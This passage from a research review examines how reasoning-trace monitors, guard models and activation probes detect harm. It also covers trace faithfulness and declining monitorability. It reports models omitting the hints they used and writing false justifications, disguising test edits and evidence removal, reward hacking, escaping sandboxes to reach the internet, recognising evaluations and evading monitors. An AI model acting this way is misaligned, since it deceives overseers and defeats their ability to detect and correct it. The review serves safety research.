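| Two flags in a row | Two neighbouring sentences | 0.5% | 11% |
| Three flags anywhere | Three sentences | 1.9% | 6% |

Real errors probably cluster. A harmless trace about treating poisoning mentions poison throughout, so a monitor that misjudges one sentence may well misjudge the next. Clustering lowers the false-alarm rate of the any-flag rule, because the false flags fall on fewer traces, but it raises the rate of the two-in-a-row rule about 20-fold. Assuming that errors are independent can therefore make a monitor look better or worse than it is. In this example, the any-flag rule's false-alarm rate is between 1% and 56% for any pattern of errors. A false-alarm rate of about 0.018% per sentence always keeps the rate per trace at or below 1%, though it may be stricter than necessary.

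Setting the threshold using whole traces is safer. The developer runs the monitor on many harmless traces, records the highest sentence score in each, and chooses a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. This method doesn't assume that sentence scores are independent, but it requires many harmless traces similar in length and subject to the ones the monitor will check. With only 100 traces, the threshold would depend on one or two unusual ones.

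Another option is a running total, a standard tool in industrial quality control:

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + s_i - d)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for sentence *i*, and *d* is an allowance set slightly above the usual score for harmless text. Harmless sentences lower the total towards zero, while a run of suspicious sentences or a single very high score raises it above the alarm threshold. Harm late in a long trace therefore counts as much as harm near the start.

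Chan and colleagues used classifiers to judge each paragraph of a trace, then compared two rules for combining the judgments. One rule flagged the trace if any paragraph was judged unsafe, and the other if most were. For three of their five models, the any-paragraph rule had an F1 score 2 to 7 points higher. For the other two, the results were almost the same, perhaps because traces limited to 500 tokens often contain few paragraphs. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, so it is unclear which rule is better.

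### Guard models on prompts, answers and traces

Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on the 5,000 cases in TRACE. They gave each guard the prompt alone, the prompt with the trace, or the prompt with the answer. Average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Fourteen of the guards scored highest on prompts and lowest on traces. The other four, all from the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families, did slightly better on traces than on answers.

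The gap between prompts and traces varied widely among guards. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on traces, while YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces, fell only from 88.3% to 84.3%. Guards can therefore do well on traces, but a good score on prompts doesn't guarantee it.

Traces are harder to classify partly because they mix safe and unsafe content and often mention dangerous subjects harmlessly. Kakkar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding, reported in *ReasoningShield*, that Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service lost as much as 20 points of F1 when applied to traces. In the TRACE results, Llama Guard 4's F1 on traces was similarly low, 12 points below its score on answers and 16 below its score on prompts.

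Even the best F1 score would be much lower in ordinary use. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. In TRACE, 46% of traces are unsafe. If only 1% of 10,000 traces were unsafe, the guard would catch about 86 of the 100 unsafe traces and wrongly flag about 1,560 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct, and F1 would fall to about 10%, even with the same error rates. For the same reason, F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets with different shares of harmful traces.

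Still, judging the whole trace at once avoids adding up errors across sentences. A monitor that flags a trace whenever any one sentence looks harmful could wrongly flag no more than about 0.3% of harmless sentences if it were to match a false-alarm rate of 15.8% on 56-sentence traces.

Whole-trace guards are less useful for showing reviewers where the problem is. Three of the guard families explain their verdicts, and Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the evidence their annotators had quoted from each trace. The best guard scored only 14.9% for word overlap. A good explanation in different words would also score badly, so the score may understate how well the guards locate harm. But a reviewer who gets an alarm that doesn't identify the right passage may have to read the entire trace.

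Attacks that encode the prompt, for example in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, caused the largest drop. On traces from these attacks, F1 was 38.9% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 15.3% for PolyGuard-8B, the second-best guard on traces overall. Part of this drop could be because few of the traces were unsafe, if the reasoning models often failed to decode the prompts.

### Finding harmful sentences

Kakkar and colleagues tested whether detectors could label individual sentences in HarmThoughts. Their activation-based detectors included linear probes and two methods that compare a sentence's activations with a direction for each behaviour. When the detectors only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest, the probes scored above 0.85 and the other methods scored 0.70–0.80. With all 16 labels, scores fell to 0.46–0.50 for the probes and 0.25–0.42 for the other methods.

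These are macro F1 scores, which weight every label equally, including rare ones. The probes' top-ranked label was correct for 62–67% of sentences, and the correct label was in the top five at least 97% of the time. Many of the errors may therefore be confusions between similar behaviours. These confusions matter more for detecting a model that is making excuses before it has written anything dangerous than for simply raising an alarm, since mistaking one harmful label for another would still raise it.

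Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56, the highest of the language models that Kakkar and colleagues used without further training. Much smaller fine-tuned Llama models scored higher, with 0.62 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.64 for the 3-billion-parameter model. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled both the training and test data, so the fine-tuned models may have learned some of Claude's labeling habits as well as the definitions. Some of the language models also failed to return a usable label, often because they refused to process harmful text. A monitor built from a safety-trained model needs a way to handle these refusals.

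All of these detectors treat each sentence separately, while Claude had the whole trace when it assigned the labels. Kakkar and colleagues expect that detectors would improve with access to the earlier reasoning, though a legal warning could still be ambiguous until the model had written more.

The activations seem to contain some of these distinctions. In QwQ-32B, the directions for overriding a refusal and for acknowledging a risk were nearly perpendicular, although the two behaviours often occur close together. This is weaker evidence than the probes' scores, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

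Even on the simpler task, accuracy is far below what a sentence-by-sentence monitor needs. If a probe raised false alarms and missed harm equally often, a macro F1 of 0.85 would mean getting about one sentence in eight wrong. With the any-flag rule, such a probe would flag nearly every harmless trace of 56 sentences. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harm. HarmThoughts has no harmless traces, so researchers can't use it to measure that trade-off for whole traces.

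### Predicting the answer from activations

Chan, Yong and Bach instead asked whether a monitor could predict from the trace that the answer would be unsafe. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, with those activations reduced to 50 numbers. They compared it with language models, a text classifier trained for the task, and the harm classifiers that come with the safety benchmarks. The table gives results on StrongREJECT for traces limited to 500 tokens. The text columns show the best text monitor on each measure.

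| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

F1 here measures how well a monitor identifies safe answers, since these were usually the minority. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The probe has the better F1 for every model, but a text monitor has the better PR-AUC for the two distilled DeepSeek models. The probe's lead on those two models therefore depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

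People also did worse than the probe. Seven computer science graduate students predicted the outcomes of 60 traces, and those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. In later interviews, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant cues such as trace length. The probe used the same 100 examples and had the highest F1, ahead of GPT-4.1.

Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict the answer more reliably than the text does. Their test counts it as an error when a harm classifier flags a harmful trace that ends in a refusal, so the result doesn't show that text monitors are bad at finding harmful content. The classifier trained for the task is a fairer comparison because it learned from the outcomes, as the probe did. It did worse than the probe on all three benchmarks, though on HarmBench its F1 was 65.0 against the probe's 73.7.

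The probe's F1 also stayed around 70 at every trace length tested, while the text classifiers' scores declined slightly as traces grew. A probe that runs once, at the end of the trace, produces only one score, so its false alarms don't build up with length. They would build up if it ran after every sentence and any high score raised an alarm. A harder test would be to train the probe only on short traces and apply it unchanged to much longer ones.

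### How early a monitor can run

Some monitors run before the model writes anything. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a detector that uses only the activations at the last token of the prompt. It tracks how strongly they point in a harmful direction from one layer to the next. The detector takes little compute and could block a harmful request immediately, but it can't detect harm that first appears in the reasoning, such as an agent's made-up summary after a failed download.

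Chan and colleagues trained a probe on complete traces, then used it to predict from partial traces whether the final answer would be safe. F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 with none of the trace to 75–80 with all of it. Random guessing scored 27 in their main test with the same model family, so much of the signal seems to be present before the reasoning begins. They suggest that a monitor needs about half of the trace to predict the answer's safety reliably.

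*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that the signal is clearer later. Activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts were only weakly separated at the last token before the reasoning, but much more clearly separated at the last token before the answer. Two differences could explain why a probe in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* still predicted refusal well at the first thinking token. The activation comparison relied on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that a trained probe can use. The probe also predicted which prompts a model would refuse, which is a different task from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

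How long a monitor can wait depends on what it is meant to prevent. In the four printed HarmThoughts examples with a clear onset, harm began within about the first 17% of the trace. A probe that waited for half the trace could still block the answer, but a user reading along would already have seen harmful reasoning. If an agent calls tools while it thinks, the probe might also be too late to prevent an action.

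### Interrupting the model

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a streaming monitor that halts a model partway through its reasoning if it finds an error. A separate language model checks each step as it arrives, with the original problem and all the earlier steps as context. It returns a verdict, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation and a short explanation.

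The monitor looks for nine types of faulty reasoning, not for harmful content:

- In understanding the problem: misreading it, missing a condition, or translating it wrongly into symbols.
- In working it out: a logical fallacy, a calculation error, or a contradiction between steps.
- In managing the reasoning: going round in a loop, drifting from the goal, or concluding too soon.

It explicitly excludes sound reasoning towards a harmful answer, so its results are evidence about whether real-time interruption is practical, but not about how well interruption would catch harm.

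With Gemini 3 Flash as the checker, the monitor located the first faulty step in 87% of 450 flawed traces. Removing the list of error types from its instructions reduced this to 63%, and reduced its success on reasoning loops from 94% to 2%. If this carries over to safety, a monitor would need a description of the behaviours to look for, not just an instruction to flag anything unsafe.

The monitor wrongly flagged two of 193 correct mathematics traces (1.04%). This rate is per trace, so it already includes the build-up of false alarms over many steps. But with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%. Mathematics traces are also a poor test of how often a safety monitor would interrupt harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

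The rate may be low partly because the instructions tell the checker not to flag speculation or self-questioning, such as "Maybe X is true". A safety monitor couldn't simply copy this rule, because self-jailbreaking is often speculative, as when a model suggests that someone who wants to steal card details might be a security professional.

Halting a model can save a lot of computation. One attack trapped a distilled DeepSeek model in a loop for more than 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than 4 seconds. But the software treats text between blank lines as one step, and in another case a looping model wrote no blank lines. The monitor received the whole loop as a single step, and the total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of each step might prevent this.

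Checking every step against the full history also takes a lot of compute. For a trace of 56 equal sentences, the checker would process about 28 times as much text as in a single pass, unless it could reuse its earlier computation. A probe needs much less compute because it uses activations the model has already computed.

A developer could therefore run a lightweight monitor on every trace and send only the ones it flags to a guard model. Suppose the lightweight monitor catches 95% of harmful traces but also flags 43% of harmless ones, as in the 56-sentence example. If the guard were as accurate as YuFeng-XGuard-8B was on TRACE, and the two made errors independently, the pair would catch about 82% of harmful traces and flag about 7% of harmless ones. The real false-alarm rate would probably be higher, since the guard is more likely to flag a harmless trace if the first monitor also flagged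 it.

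## How far a written trace shows what the model is doing

Reading every sentence of a trace helps only if the sentences contain the information a monitor needs. The text may have no effect on the answer, it may leave out something that did, or training may have shaped it to look safe. Each makes the trace less faithful, meaning it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer.

Monitoring can still work when a trace is partly unfaithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. A trace that omits half of the model's reasoning is still monitorable if the other half shows that the model is cheating.

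### Text with no effect on the answer

A model may write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, such as a paragraph comparing Paris with Lyon before it names Paris as the capital of France. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* showed that changes of stance on a harmful request often make just as little difference. A monitor that took a sentence of doubt as a sign of a coming refusal would therefore often be wrong.

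In an extreme example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers asked the model which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, yet it answered correctly. The model was following an instruction, but a fluent trace can evidently show none of the work that produced the answer.

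Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggest altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes. But a model that loses a step may reach the same answer another way, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step did nothing. The answer may also change even if the original text didn't matter, because misleading text can overturn an answer the model had settled on before it began to reason, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues.

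A monitor of activations is most likely to work when the written reasoning doesn't produce the model's answer. The activations must then produce it, as with the easy questions that Boppana and colleagues studied.

### Influences that the text leaves out

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that the user's professor favours C. A model that would otherwise have chosen B chooses C, and its trace argues for C without mentioning the professor.

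In April 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often reasoning models mention the hints they use, as the Brazilian magazine Exame recounts in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). They gave two models hints about test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

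A hint can also shape the reasoning without appearing in it, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026. For example, the professor's note might lead the model to check C first, find an argument for it and choose it. The argument would then be part of how the model reached its answer, but a reader still couldn't tell why the model started with C. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness.

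OpenAI found a similar omission in GPT-6 Astra on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted the model's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Such a shift may be visible only across many runs. For example, if an opinion raises the share of runs that end in answer C from 30% to 50%, and never moves an answer away from C, then 20 of every 50 C answers depend on the opinion, but the individual traces need not show which ones.

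Activations may help, but only if someone knows what to look for. The probe in *Catching rationalization in the act* worked on unmentioned hints because the researchers had trained it on examples of them. Developers can't train a probe for an influence that nobody has thought of.

Another remedy is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, researchers kept the original trace in context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used the hint. Monitors did better when they could read the new traces from these questions, especially if the model had originally thought only briefly. They improved less when they saw only the follow-up answers. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

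### Text that looks safe

An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests and write in its trace that it is tidying them up, which a monitor could easily read as routine maintenance. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-6 Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

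A monitor that reads activations might still detect the workaround, as one tool did when Claude Mythos Preview disguised its removal of evidence. But a probe trained on labels taken from the text would miss the same disguised behaviour as the text monitor. And if developers penalised the model whenever the probe flagged it, training might change the activations without changing the behaviour.

A plausible trace can also make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of them when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full trace.

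Missed violations are only half of a monitor's performance, because a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. OpenAI's monitorability tests therefore use a score called g-mean², which combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of good cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

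On this measure, flagging everything scores 0 and random guessing scores at most 0.25. In the AISI simulation, adding the trace lowered the monitor's true positive rate from 0.81 to 0.49. The trace therefore made the monitor worse overall on this measure, unless the monitor had wrongly flagged at least about 40% of the harmless records without the trace.

OpenAI did not explain the drop. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and both models here came from OpenAI. The company had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. Repeating the comparison with another developer's monitor would be useful. Exame also mentions other tests in which reading the trace revealed problems that the actions alone did not show.

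### How training can change the trace

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a reasoning model for its answer and doesn't score the trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that this makes traces worth reading, because a model may learn to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers without being trained to keep it out of its trace.

Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that monitoring traces works in practice. Models that exploit flaws in their reward often write something like "Let's hack" first, so a monitor that reads traces can catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions would miss. Korbak and colleagues also cite that work to warn that the trace may become a less faithful record of how the model decides if training scores the trace itself. A model penalised for writing "Let's hack" can avoid the penalty by not hacking, or by hacking without writing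 it down.

While training recent models, OpenAI accidentally let the graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, see the traces. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Perhaps a limited amount of such training pressure on the traces does little harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

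Hiding the trace from the graders removes only the direct pressure. Let the model write a trace *r* and an answer *a* to a prompt *x*, and let the reward *R* depend on the prompt and answer alone. The basic update in reinforcement learning follows the gradient

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(r \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, r)\big)\big]$$

The first term inside the brackets changes the probability of the trace, even though the reward isn't computed from the trace. Suppose frank traces tend to lead to answers that disclose a shortcut, while euphemistic traces lead to answers that hide it. Penalising the disclosures will then make frank traces rarer. The model may keep taking the shortcut, or the same update may teach it to stop, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened.

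Korbak and colleagues describe other indirect ways that training can make traces less revealing. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a habit of making one look good may spread to the other. If people who rate answers can also see the traces, they may reward traces that look good. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training environments, the habits most likely to survive over many runs are those that the traces didn't reveal.

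Korbak and colleagues allow that supervising the trace during training could make a model reason more safely, and that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. They conclude that monitoring traces is useful but fragile, and that developers should measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train or deploy a model.

### Why hard tasks reveal more

A model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, or because it can't do the task otherwise. Korbak and colleagues call these propensity and necessity. A change in training can remove the propensity, but the necessity comes from how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

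To produce one token, a transformer runs its activations through a fixed stack of *L* layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but a result from a late layer can't return to an early layer at the same position or any later one. The only way back is for the model to write a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. For an answer of one token, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore

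$$\text{without a trace: } L \qquad\qquad \text{with a trace of } n \text{ tokens: } (n+1)L$$

If a task needs more sequential steps than *L* allows, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the trace. Models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, so those results should usually be readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence from a study by Emmons and colleagues that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. The paper proposes tracking a trace's legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and its coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains).

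OpenAI's 2025 study compared monitors that read traces with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, the monitors that read traces did substantially better, and models became easier to monitor when they thought for longer. Giving a monitor more computation helped more when it could read the trace. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user, where models were very hard to monitor.

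The study also found that developers can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a larger one that thinks briefly. The smaller model can perform nearly as well, but it takes more computation to run. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

This is encouraging for failures deep inside long traces, since long traces give a model the most room to reveal what it is doing. But the argument from necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a model might write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. For example, an agent that has failed to download a report can invent a summary of it.

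### What newer models can do without a trace

Fewer tasks now require a written trace. Researchers at AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These times are estimates of difficulty, and results in mathematics may not carry over to planning or sabotage.

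Design changes could let models do more computation without a written trace. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers more than once. Running the whole stack *k* times would raise the limit on computation without a trace from *L* to *kL*. The experts whom Fortune describes as alarmed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning became unreadable. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

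Models are also gaining control over what they write in their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, it tested whether models could follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

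Models still have limited control over what appears in long reasoning traces. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly instructed to, but rarely managed it throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), reports that better text prediction in base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. The 2025 study had found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, but it covered only two training runs and noted that larger ones might differ. Astra's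 control over its trace rose during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI was fairly confident that graders applied no significant direct pressure.

The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

### How monitorable Astra is

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It stresses that this finding comes largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that newer models told to avoid detection escape some monitors more often than earlier models did, though greater control over the trace does not always help them. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2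 Astra and Sol* that monitors reading both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts.

The decline also appears outside adversarial tests. OpenAI found that Astra's traces were less informative than Sol's at most lengths, even when nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors given everything generally did worse.

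Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly so. A model's average monitorability depends on how informative its traces are at each length, *m(ℓ)*, and on the share of its traces that have that length, *w(ℓ)*:

$$M = \sum_{\ell} w(\ell)\, m(\ell)$$

Suppose two models' traces both score 0.4 when short and 0.8 when long. If a quarter of the first model's traces are short and three quarters of the second's are, their averages are 0.7 and 0.5, even though their traces are equally informative at any given length. Making the second model think for longer would close this gap. It would probably also close much of the gap between Astra and Sol, which narrowed in longer traces. But that gap persisted in two of the test environments, including the questions with a patient's opinion, where the trace was long enough to mention the influence and still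 omitted it.

These figures may not carry over to real use, because models often recognise tests. In a November 2026 OpenAI study described by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions that researchers analysed from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. The true rates of suspicion could be higher, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

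AISI's tests of other models also suggest a wider decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, which should make comparisons between developers easier.

### Monitoring as one layer

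OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Its monitoring no longer depends on the written trace alone. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes first look for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

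OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system. In the replay, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system since the attack, and those agents mostly planned openly in their traces, so the replay is weak evidence about failures that the text conceals. A better test is a live case from September 2026, in which a model exploited a network misconfiguration during training to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

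If later models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is studying whether future training runs can reverse the increase in control over the trace, and whether activation monitoring or training models to confess could replace some of the information monitors now get from the text. It says it will not accept further losses beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations.
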